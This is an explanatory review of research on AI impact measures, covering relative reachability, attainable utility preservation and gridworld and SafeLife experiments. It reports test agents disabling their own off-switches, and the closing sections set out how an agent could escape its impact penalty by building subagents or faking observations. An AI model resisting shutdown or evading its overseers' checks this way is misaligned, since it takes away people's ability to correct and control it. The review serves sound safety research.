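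A fourth test concerned shutdown. In this world the agent can disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reaches its goal. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under the versions of relative reachability that counted only losses, and left it alone under those that also counted gains. Staying on gives the agent more options than being switched off, and a measure of losses alone ignores that gain. But counting gains brings back offsetting in the vase world, so no version of relative reachability with the inaction baseline passed both tests. There were no results for the stepwise baseline in this world, because the method of simulating inaction assumed a deterministic environment, where each action has only one possible result, and this world isn't deterministic.

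### When undoing an effect is right

After these experiments, Krakovna considered the stepwise baseline clearly better, but she changed her mind two years later. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door of a house to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. People would want the agent to close the door behind it, which offsets the effect of opening it.

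The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door. The forward simulation predicts that the vase will break, so the agent is penalised when it opens the door, whether or not it closes it afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. The original inaction baseline compares the agent's world with one where the agent never left and the vase is whole, so the agent avoids a penalty by closing the door.

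But the inaction baseline would also make the agent put the rescued vase back on its belt. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the two cases differ because saving the vase is the purpose of taking it off the belt, while opening the door is only a means of getting to the store. They recommend using the inaction baseline and relying on the task reward to protect effects that are part of the task. If the agent earns a reward in every state where the vase is whole, rather than only once for the rescue, it loses reward by putting the vase back.

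Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections to this. First, a state in which the task is complete can still contain bad side effects, and a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing the task may also make it ignore them. Second, some tasks have no single point of completion, because the agent earns reward bit by bit as it works. Third, an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a new reason to prevent its operators from switching it off. They conclude that offsetting is still an unsolved problem.

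Daniel Filan, who interviewed Krakovna for AXRP, added that the good consequences of a task can be very hard to list. People want a cure for cancer so that patients live longer and do things with the extra time, and a reward function would have to protect all of that. Krakovna agreed that this was difficult. She suggested resetting the baseline when the agent completes its task, but called this "a bit hacky" and said she had no good answer.

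Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal diagram of the environment. The agent would have to leave alone whatever the completed task causes, but could undo its other effects. This resembles the exemption that Taylor et al. suggested and has a similar weakness. In one of Filan's test cases, an agent builds a nuclear power plant and should then clean up the pollution. The plant causes the pollution just as the cure causes the longer lives, so the agent can't tell from the diagram alone which of the two effects to undo.

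### Keeping future tasks possible

The 2020 paper also tries to derive a measure of impact from the reason why people care about side effects. If nobody ever used the room again, a broken vase wouldn't matter. It matters because somebody may later want to put flowers in it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore give the agent an extra reward for being able to carry out possible future tasks from the state in which it leaves the world:

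r_aux(s) = β D(s) Σ_i F(i) V_i(s)

Each future task i is to reach one particular state. F(i) is the probability of that task and is the same for every goal state. V_i(s) is the discounted value of reaching the goal from s, which is γ^n if reaching it is certain to take n steps. D(s) is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before then. The weight β sets how much future tasks matter, and the designer picks the highest value at which the agent still completes its current task. If the only future task is to return to the starting state, the formula becomes a reward for reversibility.

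On its own, this reward causes interference again. Suppose a world has only two states, one with a sandwich and one where a person has eaten it, and the person will eat it on the first turn unless the agent intervenes. The agent can reach both states from the first, but it can never get the sandwich back from the second. One possible future task requires the sandwich and the other requires it to be gone. If the tasks are equally likely, β is 1 and γ is 0.9, letting the person eat adds 0.45 to the agent's reward, while guarding the sandwich adds about 0.86. The agent has an incentive to interfere here unless the task that requires the sandwich to be gone is at least ten times as likely as the other.

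Krakovna and colleagues generalise the example into a precise definition of interference. They set the task reward to zero, so the agent receives only the extra reward. An interference incentive exists if some policy then earns more than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. An agent without a task should have no reason to depart from the baseline.

To satisfy this condition, they add an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy since the start. For each future task, both agents set out for the goal from wherever they are, and the real agent gets the reward only when both have arrived. If it gets there first, it has to wait. In a deterministic environment, where the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the value of the task is

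V_i(s, s′) = γ^max(n, n′)

In the sandwich world, the reference agent has let the person eat, so it can never complete the task that needs the sandwich, and neither agent earns anything for that task. Guarding the sandwich now adds only about 0.41, compared with 0.45 for letting the person eat, because the real agent would have to dispose of the sandwich before it could complete the other task.

The general proof uses the fact that max(n, n′) is at least n′. This means γ^max(n, n′) is at most γ^n′, which is what the agent would earn if it were in the baseline state itself. This holds for every task and time step, so no policy can earn more than the baseline policy. In the deterministic case, the method also gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline. Krakovna found this reassuring because she considered the original formula somewhat ad hoc.

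The proof applies only to deterministic environments. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person who enters a room and has a 10 per cent chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not prevent the accident, and should not break the vase itself in the other 90 per cent of cases. Suppose a later task needs the vase, and whether the accident happens is random and independent for the real agent and the reference agent. If the real agent leaves the person alone, both agents have a whole vase with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If it stops the person, the probability rises to 0.9, so it gains by interfering. The gain disappears if the same random events happen to both agents, because the reference agent then loses its vase in exactly the cases where the real one would. A simulator can do this by reusing its random numbers, but it is unclear how to do it in the real world.

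The proof also assumes that the designer supplies a baseline policy, and it covers only an agent without a task reward. Filan pointed out on AXRP that the condition determines which policy is best for such an agent but not how the other policies rank. That ranking matters once the agent has a task, because it then has to choose among policies that depart from the baseline. Krakovna accepted this and called her definition a candidate and "not the final answer".

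The experiments used the sushi and box worlds, a stationary vase, and two versions of the puzzle game Sokoban in which the agent collects coins and can trap two or three boxes. Without an extra reward, the agent caused one side effect per episode with the vase, one with the box, and two and three in the Sokoban worlds. A reward for reversibility helped only with the vase, because in the other worlds the task was irreversible and the agent lost that reward whatever it did. The exact future-task method avoided every side effect in the worlds where it could run, but without the reference agent it led the agent to take the sushi every time.

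The exact method ran out of memory on the larger Sokoban world, and a neural network that estimated the values instead was less reliable. It took the sushi 0.05 times per episode with the reference agent and 0.64 times without it. It also caused an average of 0.12 side effects with the vase, 0.22 with the box, 0.53 in the smaller Sokoban world and 1.04 in the larger one. An ordinary agent caused about three times as many in the larger world, but that world is still tiny. According to NeurIPS's meta-review of *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), some reviewers were initially concerned about the gridworlds, simple rewards and reliance on determinism, but the reply and proposed changes satisfied them.

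### Human values in the baseline, the measure and the weight

These methods were meant to reduce how much a designer has to specify about what people want. Lindner and colleagues find that choosing the baseline, deviation measure and penalty weight all involve decisions the designer can't make well without knowing what people want.

They argue that a baseline should represent a safe policy, and doing nothing is often unsafe. A car on a highway will probably crash if its driver does nothing. The stepwise baseline is particularly bad here, because at every step it compares the driver's action with letting go of the wheel. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed a similar problem on a winding road, where the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car because the car would crash by default. Using "follow the road" as the baseline would solve this, but someone has to know that a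 car should follow the road.

Krakovna and colleagues instead want the baseline to represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, so that the agent isn't penalised for outcomes it didn't cause. This makes sense for the person eating sushi, but it is much less convincing for an agent that is already driving, because other people depend on it to keep acting. Simulating inaction forward has a related flaw, which Lindner and colleagues illustrate with jumping. In the simulation, the agent jumps and then does nothing more, so the penalty includes a bad landing that the agent would actually have avoided. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's own policy instead.

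Any baseline that consists of a single course of events also brings back the problem of chaotic effects, because a powerful predictor would find large differences from the baseline after almost any action. A high penalty weight would make the agent do nothing, while a low one would no longer deter it from causing a hurricane. Lindner and colleagues suggest returning to Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of probabilities, but in 2021 they knew of no working method that used it.

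For the deviation measure, their example is an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. Some reactions release harmless oxygen and others release poison. If a poisonous reaction yields as much product with less waste, the AI prefers it unless the penalty weight is so high that the AI shuts the plant down. The measure would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so for free.

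Relative reachability counts states, but it still has this problem because treating all states as equally important is also a judgement about value. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people care much more about some states than others, and suggest learning a weight for each state from human feedback. The later paper suggests learning the probabilities of future tasks in the same way.

Like Armstrong and Levinstein's measure, relative reachability needs a coarse description of the world. Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast that the description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing what people care about, so it might distinguish a red vase from a green one but ignore the exact positions of the molecules. She hoped that an agent trained on human tasks would learn suitable features by itself, but hadn't tried this. Lindner and colleagues expect an advanced system may benefit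 from changing its own features to improve its predictions, in which case the designer would no longer control how coarse they are.

The penalty weight then determines how much of this impact is acceptable for the sake of the task. Krakovna described the usual method as lowering the weight until the agent does something, and accepted Armstrong and Levinstein's warning that a step could skip the safe range. She defended the method on the grounds that a range of weights had worked in the box world and that designers could tune the weight in a simulation that resembles the real environment. But she said it was unclear whether this would carry over to more complex environments. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the agent could instead ask its designer for feedback when the impact is large. This would avoid a fixed trade-off between the task and the damage, but would require a designer who can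 judge the effects the agent asks about.

Krakovna largely conceded the point about values in her AXRP interview and still considered the baseline an open question. The inaction baseline becomes less relevant the longer an agent runs, because it compares the outcome with a world where the agent has been idle for months or years. She thought there might be no elegant answer, but she was more confident that any good measure would include the loss of options in some form.

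### Inaction as a standard for judging an agent

Some recent work uses the world without the agent as a baseline for evaluating the agent, but not in its reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines baseline value as the value the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent, and counts anything lower as harmful. The paper models the agent's absence directly, so the baseline includes whatever people would go on doing without it. In this respect it is closer to Armstrong and Levinstein's AI that nobody turns on than to an agent that chooses "noop" on every turn.

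A robot that knocks over a vase may fall below baseline value without causing a catastrophe, so they add a second reference point. Orthogonal value is the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with the designer's preferences and that a very short computer program can describe. In the building game Minecraft, for example, it could be the value of a world filled with random blocks where people had spent years building a city. They call a performance V η-catastrophic if

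V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

where V∅ is baseline value, V⊥ is orthogonal value and η is a number between 0 and 1. At η = 0 the agent only has to do no better than baseline value, and at η = 1 it has to have wiped out the whole difference between the two values.

They calculate both values for a 48-by-48 grid with one place the designer wants to be near and another the designer wants to avoid. Past human effort has already brought the world close to the good place, and without the agent people continue to move it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable starting point and 3.7 from further improvement. The orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieves 3.9 or less is therefore at least 0.5-catastrophic.

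Because the agent earns nothing for matching this baseline, the definition gives it no incentive to interfere or offset. But the definition doesn't restrain the agent either, and it requires a reward function that represents the designer's true preferences. Impact measures were supposed to make such a function unnecessary. Marklund and colleagues also mention a related baseline that Kosoy proposed in 2021, for a setting in which an agent can hand each decision to a human. This baseline is the value the agent would achieve by always doing so, which makes the default a person acting normally rather than an agent doing nothing.

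## Penalising changes in what the agent could achieve

Relative reachability measures which states an agent can still reach, whereas attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures how well the agent could still pursue goals other than its task. Alexander Turner first described AUP in a 2018 forum post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) tested it.

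"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" describes specifying a reward function as a game with many rounds, in which designers supply a reward function, watch what the agent does, and correct the function when something goes wrong. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, the designers lose one round. If it wrecks expensive equipment, correcting the reward function won't undo the damage. The agent therefore needs to stay able to pursue the correct goal, even though nobody has specified it yet. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) tries to achieve this by keeping the agent able to pursue many other goals, in the hope that this also preserves its ability to pursue the correct one.

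### How the penalty works

The designer chooses a set of auxiliary goals, which are extra reward functions that serve only to measure impact. For each one, the agent learns a separate set of Q-values. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

where ∅ means doing nothing for one step, so the baseline is stepwise inaction. The agent then maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

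where R is the task reward and λ is the penalty weight.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and the scale and the weight are both 1 (all numbers here are invented). The agent expects its operators to shut it down and could disable the off-switch. Staying on would raise each auxiliary Q-value by 3, so the penalty is 6. If disabling the switch gains the agent 4 on its task, it would end up 2 worse off, so it leaves the switch alone. A harmless step to the side might change each Q-value by 0.1, for a penalty of 0.2, and the agent takes that step whenever it gains more than 0.2 on its task.

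Turner and colleagues scale the penalty because the size of a reward function is arbitrary. Multiplying an auxiliary reward by ten doesn't change which behaviour earns the most of it, but it would make that goal's part of the unscaled penalty ten times as large. They divide the penalty by the sum of the auxiliary Q-values for doing nothing, which turns it into a fraction of what the agent could have achieved anyway.

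The penalty needs to cover gains in ability as well as losses, even though nobody minds if the agent gets better at pursuing the correct goal. In the example, disabling the switch raises both Q-values, so a penalty on losses alone would be zero and the agent would disable the switch for the 4 points. Designers need the agent to be able to pursue the corrected goal, but they also need to remain able to make the correction.

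*Towards a New Impact Measure* works through a case in which the agent expects, with 95 per cent probability, that a person will try to shut it down. It has three auxiliary goals, each worth 1 if the agent stays on and 0 if it doesn't. Disabling the switch changes the outcome in 95 per cent of cases, so the average penalty is 0.95. If the agent shuts itself down, it changes the outcome in the other 5 per cent, for a penalty of 0.05. Turner divides both penalties by 0.5, the assumed impact of a small reference action such as making one paperclip. The penalty for disabling the switch becomes 1.9, more than the highest possible task score of 1, so the agent never does it. The penalty for shutting itself down becomes only 0.1, a much weaker deterrent.

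### Why random goals might be enough

In the first experiments, each auxiliary goal gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. These goals contain no information about crates, vases or people, so it isn't obvious why preserving the agent's ability to achieve them should protect anything people care about.

Turner and colleagues' explanation is that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. A destroyed agent can't achieve anything, and breaking a machine makes the agent less able to achieve every goal that needs the machine. If these abilities were unrelated, a designer would have to sample an enormous number of random goals before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects". Five random goals were enough in a world with a crate that the agent could trap in a corner.

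Turner told AXRP that he had no formal explanation for this in 2019. He said he later wrote a paper on why optimal agents tend to seek power, partly to find an explanation.

Relative reachability is a special case of AUP in which each auxiliary goal is to reach one particular state, and only decreases in the agent's ability to reach it are penalised. It needs a reachability value for every pair of states, while AUP needs only a Q-function for each auxiliary goal, which should make AUP easier to use in larger environments. AUP also lets designers choose auxiliary goals that matter to them. Turner and colleagues imagine training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and reusing the learned Q-functions as auxiliary goals for a more ambitious task. The agent would then be penalised for anything that affected vases, cleanliness or the equipment, without anyone listing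 the possible accidents.

### The gridworld tests

Turner and colleagues used five small gridworlds. In four of them the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square, and in the fifth it earns 1 for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Each world has one possible side effect, which subtracts 2 from a score hidden from the agent. The side effects are trapping a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off-switch, putting the rescued vase back on the belt, and blocking a pallet that is on its way to a person. In the off-switch world, as in the shutdown test for relative reachability, the agent can reach the goal only by disabling the switch, which here it must do within two steps, so the best outcome is to fail the task.

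They compared the full method with versions that each changed one part of it. The defaults were 30 random auxiliary goals and a penalty weight of 0.67.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without forward simulation | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
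| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The version without forward simulation fails the off-switch test because of a delayed effect. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch immediately has a value of 250. Doing nothing has a value of 249, because an agent pursuing that goal could still disable the switch on its next move. The penalty is therefore only 1, although the difference between staying on and being off is 250. This version leaves the switch alone only when the penalty weight is above 1. But finishing the task ends the episode, so the agent can no longer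 achieve any auxiliary goal and the scaled penalty is exactly 1. With a weight above 1, the agent therefore never finishes the task in any of these worlds.

The full method simulated inaction for nine steps to capture the whole effect, as Krakovna and colleagues did with the stepwise baseline. It relied on a perfect model of the environment.

The results are also weaker evidence for attainable utility itself than the table suggests. Turner and colleagues attribute AUP's advantage in these worlds to two design choices: using the stepwise baseline and counting gains as well as losses. They expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it did the same.

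### SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved to a much larger setting called SafeLife, a set of test worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid come alive, survive or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, and a small disturbance can spread across the grid for many steps. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, who introduced SafeLife in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), thought AUP and relative reachability needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments like these.

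The agent earns reward for creating grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. Green patterns lie in the way, and the task reward ignores them. The side-effect score compares where the green cells are at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4 to the score.

SafeLife has billions of states, so the agent could not learn Q-values for a reward function that gives each state a random value. Turner and colleagues instead had the agent take random actions for 100,000 steps, trained a neural network to compress each observation into a single number, and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning Q-values for this reward and the last 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty.

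The main comparison was with an agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on the task reward alone. Another agent received a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. Most tasks used four sets of eight randomly generated worlds, with five training runs on each set.

| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's reward, relative to PPO | Agent penalised for any change |
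|---|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy version | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Create grey cells while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

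The crude penalty did well on side effects in the first three tasks because little in those worlds changes unless the agent changes it, so the penalty almost matched the hidden score. In the fourth task, new cells kept appearing whatever the agent did, and the agent wandered erratically. AUP did much better there, and its lighter penalty on reversible changes also let the agent push crates on the way to its goal.

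Wainwright and Eckersley speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance on the task. Turner and colleagues reply that this may be true of a perfect agent but need not be true of one still learning. AUP earned more reward than PPO on two of the four tasks, and they suspect the penalty happened to guide learning in a useful direction.

They couldn't explain why four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one in SafeLife, when more goals had reduced side effects in the gridworlds. At high penalty weights, the agent stopped moving. In the main comparison, they evaluated the agents on the same worlds used for training. In a separate experiment with a new world in every episode, AUP again had fewer side effects than PPO at every setting they tried. None of the tasks tested shutdown, so SafeLife provides no evidence on whether penalising gains in ability keeps a more capable agent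 under control.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the penalty weight while the agent runs. It uses conformal methods, a family of statistical techniques for keeping errors near a chosen rate, to guarantee a limit on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. This removes some of the guesswork from setting the weight, but a limit on the average rate offers little protection if a single failure could be irreversible.

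### Impact as a change in power

Turner came to think that earlier work had addressed the wrong question. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), written under his forum name, TurnTrout, he argues that people call an event a big deal when it changes their ability to get what they want, not when it changes a lot of the world. Losing your keys or failing an important exam barely changes the world physically, but either can matter a great deal.

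Turner gave another example in a forum exchange with Krakovna and others. One action permanently rotates a distant shell of the universe that nobody can ever visit, and another ruins the Earth but leaves the agent what it needs to survive. Turner argued that a measure based on which states the agent can reach would give the rotation the maximum penalty, because every state with the old arrangement is now out of reach. The agent could never have used that part of the universe, so the rotation would hardly change its ability to achieve most goals, while ruining the Earth would change that ability enormously.

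This argument is about people's abilities, but the formula measures the agent's. Filan raised this on AXRP, pointing out that a broken vase is bad because its owner can't put it on the table any more. Turner answered that nobody knows how to list everything a person could do, whereas the agent's actions are easy to specify. If people can still correct the agent, and the agent can still do what they want after the correction, their losses are limited. He accepted that the two kinds of ability can differ, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner.

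Measuring people's abilities directly would create a different problem. A commenter on Turner's post noted that people's sense of what they can achieve depends on what they believe, so an AI could preserve that sense by deceiving them. Turner added the example of an AI that distracts a person who is about to realise they are driving off a cliff, because realising it would lower their estimate of what they can achieve. He agreed that the mathematics wasn't ready to serve as an explicit objective. He saw AUP as a way around the problem, because it penalises the agent for disempowering people without trying to measure what they want.

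Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture holds that an agent with a badly chosen goal would cause a catastrophe mainly by taking power that people need for their own purposes. Money, computers and control over other people are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals would have reason to take them. If the conjecture is true, designers could prevent most catastrophes by penalising gains in power, without describing everything they value. Turner gave the conjecture a 70 per cent chance of being true, and acknowledged that some goals might directly require a catastrophe.

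For very capable agents, he suggested using the task itself as the auxiliary goal. The agent would earn reward for making progress but receive a penalty for becoming more able to make progress. An agent that makes paperclips with the machines it has would receive a small penalty, while one that takes over a steelworks first would receive a large one.

This version might also address Armstrong and Levinstein's warning that gradually reducing the penalty weight could skip the safe range. Turner hopes that a catastrophic plan requires perhaps ten times as much power as a reasonable one. In the earlier factory example, the takeover had only one and a half times the impact of the modest job, and no weight made the agent choose the modest job. If the takeover instead had ten times the impact, the agent would choose the modest job at any weight between about 0.006 and 0.05. Operators lowering the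 weight in small steps would see useful work well before they reached the dangerous range. But this depends on catastrophic plans really requiring much more power, and on the formula measuring the difference correctly.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* lists several ways an agent might evade the penalty. The agent could build a device that feeds it whatever observations would keep its auxiliary Q-values unchanged, delay an effect until after the period that the penalty covers, or build a subagent. Most of these tricks involve a step that serves only to reduce the penalty, so Turner proposed an extra penalty on any action that doesn't make the main goal more attainable than doing nothing would. He did not claim that the method was safe for an AI with general, human-level abilities.

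### The case for pessimism

In 2019 a grant-maker who had recommended funding for Turner wrote that work on impact measures was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems of AI alignment. Turner responded by asking other researchers on LessWrong why they might agree.

Several critics thought that a safe setting would leave the agent with little to do. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wanted a measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe, and let the agent do useful work. He expected a measure that met the first two conditions to do badly on the third. He thought AUP would forbid most interesting plans as well as catastrophic ones, and that a penalty weight low enough to allow the interesting plans would probably allow catastrophic ones too. In response, Turner proposed starting with a very small allowance for impact and increasing it slowly, so that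 the first successful plan would have hardly any unnecessary impact. The SafeLife results show that the penalty need not hurt the agent's performance much in a small world, but those worlds contain nothing like the dangerous plans that worried Shah.

The researcher Abram Demski disliked giving people a setting that trades safety against capability. He also worried that the agent would still search as hard as it could for the highest score, and so would find any flaw in the penalty. He preferred agents that don't push any objective to its extreme.

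Krakovna questioned whether random goals would work outside a gridworld. A random reward over a few dozen states is bound to depend on where the crate is, but a random reward over states of the real world would depend almost entirely on details such as the positions of air molecules. Turner asked about using a single auxiliary goal that rewards the agent for being switched on, and Krakovna agreed that this would avoid the problem. But breaking a vase doesn't affect whether the agent is on, so a penalty based on that goal would discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch but not from breaking the vase. Krakovna thought designers might do better with a broad sample of things people care about, which could still be easier to specify than human values as a whole.

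A penalty on all large changes also blocks good ones. One critic of AUP argued that it allows an agent to warn people of a natural disaster only if it would also allow the agent to cause one. Suppose a dam is about to fail, and people will repair it if the agent warns them. The agent's auxiliary Q-values add up to 2 if the dam fails and 8 if it holds. Warning people raises the total from 2 to 8, and sabotaging a sound dam lowers it from 8 to 2, so the unscaled penalty is 6 in both cases. Dividing by the total for doing nothing makes this worse, because the penalty becomes 3 for the warning and only 0.75 for the sabotage.

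Turner replied that the task reward would separate the warning from the sabotage, because an agent whose task is to protect people gains from giving the warning and gains nothing from sabotage. He also expected the agent to avoid anything that would make people more likely to shut it down. The critic answered that people might never discover who caused the disaster, and that impact measures exist for cases where a harmful act serves the agent's goal in a way nobody foresaw. Turner conceded that if a disaster threatened the people who control the agent, preventing it would count as a large impact, because those people affect what the agent can do, but he thought a low-impact agent was the wrong choice for rescuing humanity anyway.

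Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that the worst outcomes would involve one large act. He expected AI to make the world change faster and become harder to understand, until people had to rely on AI for everything and could no longer choose the world's direction. He thought low impact made sense if everyone had agreed not to transform the world and the main danger was doing so by accident, but he considered that situation unlikely. The power argument only partly resolves his concern, because small gains by many separate AIs could add up, as they could under Armstrong and Levinstein's measures.

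By 2021 Turner had become less enthusiastic about using the method to restrain a very powerful AI, though he told AXRP that it might still help with practical problems, such as stopping a robot from breaking things. He argued that even if designers had a dial that correctly set how much impact an AI could have, competing companies would each be tempted to turn it up a little, and one would probably go too far. He also said that the approach doesn't address inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained AI to adopt the objective its designers gave it.

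He has since called it a misconception that a reward function describes an agent's goal. He sees rewards as more like instructions for how strongly to adjust the system after each example. If he is right, subtracting an impact penalty from the reward would change what the agent learns, but it wouldn't guarantee that the trained agent tries to keep its impact low.

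## Subagents that escape the penalty

A subagent is an agent that another agent builds or sets in motion. The attainable utility penalty measures only what the original agent could achieve, so if that agent builds a second robot, the robot can become powerful without adding to the penalty. Turner listed this as a possible evasion in 2018. Armstrong worked it out in detail in a series of forum posts in February 2020, then rewrote most of the series as one long post, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*.

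### The robot and the teleporter

*Appendix*, the post with Armstrong's first example, describes a robot in a long corridor with a blue button at the far end. The agent earns its reward when a robot presses the button. Every three squares along the corridor, an alcove contains a glowing square, and a robot that reaches one can teleport anywhere from then on. Learning to teleport represents becoming very powerful.

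The penalty uses a single auxiliary goal, standing on a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting. The robot's ability to achieve this goal therefore depends on its distance from a teleporter. It starts two moves away from one and incurs a penalty for any step that changes this distance. So far, a high penalty weight has the intended effect. The robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from the nearest teleporter, and presses the blue button without ever learning to teleport.

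Now suppose spare parts lie near the robot. The robot stays two moves from a teleporter while it assembles a subagent on a neighbouring square. The subagent then walks to the teleporter and teleports to the blue button, while the first robot stands still. Building the subagent is worthwhile whenever walking to the button would take about three turns longer than building it. If the first robot itself had to be on the button, the subagent could carry it there.

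Once the subagent is running, the first robot does nothing. The stepwise inaction baseline compares each of the robot's actions with doing nothing, so the robot then incurs no penalty, whatever the subagent does. Only the steps that lead up to the subagent's activation can be penalised.

### Building it for free

Armstrong's longer post uses a second gridworld to show how the agent avoids a penalty for those steps too. The agent again earns its reward when a robot reaches a blue button. The auxiliary goal R now gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a red button, which is eight moves away. The agent could therefore get γ⁸ for this goal, or about 0.66 if the discount factor γ is 0.95 (an invented value). The penalty measures changes in this number.

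The agent assembles the subagent without legs, programs it to do nothing for its first two turns and whatever the agent wants after that, and then attaches the legs. The penalty depends on how much of R the agent could get if it now walked straight to the red button. A subagent that stands still for two turns can neither help nor get in the way, so that amount is the same as if the agent had built nothing, and the penalty is zero. But the agent stands still instead of walking to the button, and two turns later the subagent can do anything.

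The agent has to fix the robot's program early and make it hard to change. If it finished a general-purpose robot and chose the program afterwards, there would be a moment when it could send the robot to the red button. That option might increase what the agent could get for R, and the penalty would count the increase.

Armstrong also gives a general version. For each auxiliary goal, the penalty for building the subagent is

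|Q_R(s, build) − Q_R(s, ∅)|

where Q_R(s, build) is what the agent could get for R if it built the subagent and then pursued R as well as possible. The agent programs the subagent to watch for exactly this behaviour. If the agent starts pursuing R, the subagent takes itself apart and the world is as it was before. If the agent does anything else, the subagent gets on with the agent's real goal. The two Q-values are then equal and the penalty is zero. The agent never pursues R, so the subagent never takes itself apart.

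The subagent could also stay intact and help or hinder the agent just enough to keep the Q-value unchanged. Adding more auxiliary goals doesn't necessarily make this harder. If the subagent can see which goal the agent has started to pursue, it only has to adjust the agent's chances of achieving that one.

### When the subagent is never fully free

The designs that Krakovna and Turner tested also simulated inaction forward for several steps, to catch delayed effects. Armstrong considers a more general simulation, in which the agent follows some baseline policy π₀ for a number of turns before it pursues R. He lets the subagent do as it likes, except that it must preserve the agent's ability to achieve R as long as the agent follows π₀. If the agent ever departs from π₀, that restriction ends.

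The penalty is again zero, because the agent always follows π₀ in the simulation and the subagent therefore protects the agent's abilities. In reality, the agent stands still. As soon as π₀ would have required the agent to do something else, the subagent can tell that it is not in the simulated situation, and it is no longer restrained.

This doesn't work if π₀ is inaction, as it was in the published experiments. The real agent then behaves just like the simulated one, so the subagent never gets the signal that would release it and has to keep protecting the agent's abilities. The same is true if the simulation uses the agent's actual policy, which Lindner and colleagues later recommended for other reasons. In both cases, the comparison becomes an inaction baseline that starts when the agent builds the subagent. Armstrong suggested elsewhere in the series that the agent could get around this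 by making a tiny movement, which would incur a tiny penalty but signal to the subagent that the simulated case doesn't apply.

Under an inaction baseline, the subagent is only partly restricted. In the second gridworld nothing happens unless the agent acts, so the baseline value stays at γ⁸. Armstrong starts with a penalty on gains alone:

max(0, γ^d − γ⁸)

where d is the agent's distance from the red button. To avoid the penalty, the agent has to stay at least eight squares away. The short route to the blue button passes too close, so the agent takes a winding corridor that needs 28 turns. With γ at 0.95, this earns about 0.24. A subagent could take the short route in nine turns. Even if the agent spends five turns building it, the reward is worth about 0.49, and building it pays off as long as it takes fewer than 19 turns.

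On its way, the subagent passes the red button and could step onto it in one move. The penalty doesn't count this, because the agent itself is still eight moves away. The agent avoids the penalty only if it gives up control of the subagent. If the agent could shout "go south!" and the subagent would obey, the agent could have the button pressed on the next turn, and the penalty would count that ability.

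An agent can do better by building a subagent even if building it incurs some penalty. The gridworld has a one-way door that stops the agent from returning to the red button once it is near the blue one. Without the door, the last part of the winding corridor would bring the agent within reach of the red button, and walking that part would add about 0.37 in penalties. The agent would then do better to build a subagent if building it added less than 0.37.

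The penalty still restricts the subagent. If the short route runs over the red button, a subagent that takes it will press the button, and the agent could get the reward for R just by waiting. The agent's Q-value for R rises as the subagent approaches the button, and so does the penalty, so the subagent has to take a longer route. In the teleporter world, the subagent can learn to teleport but can't teleport to the red button.

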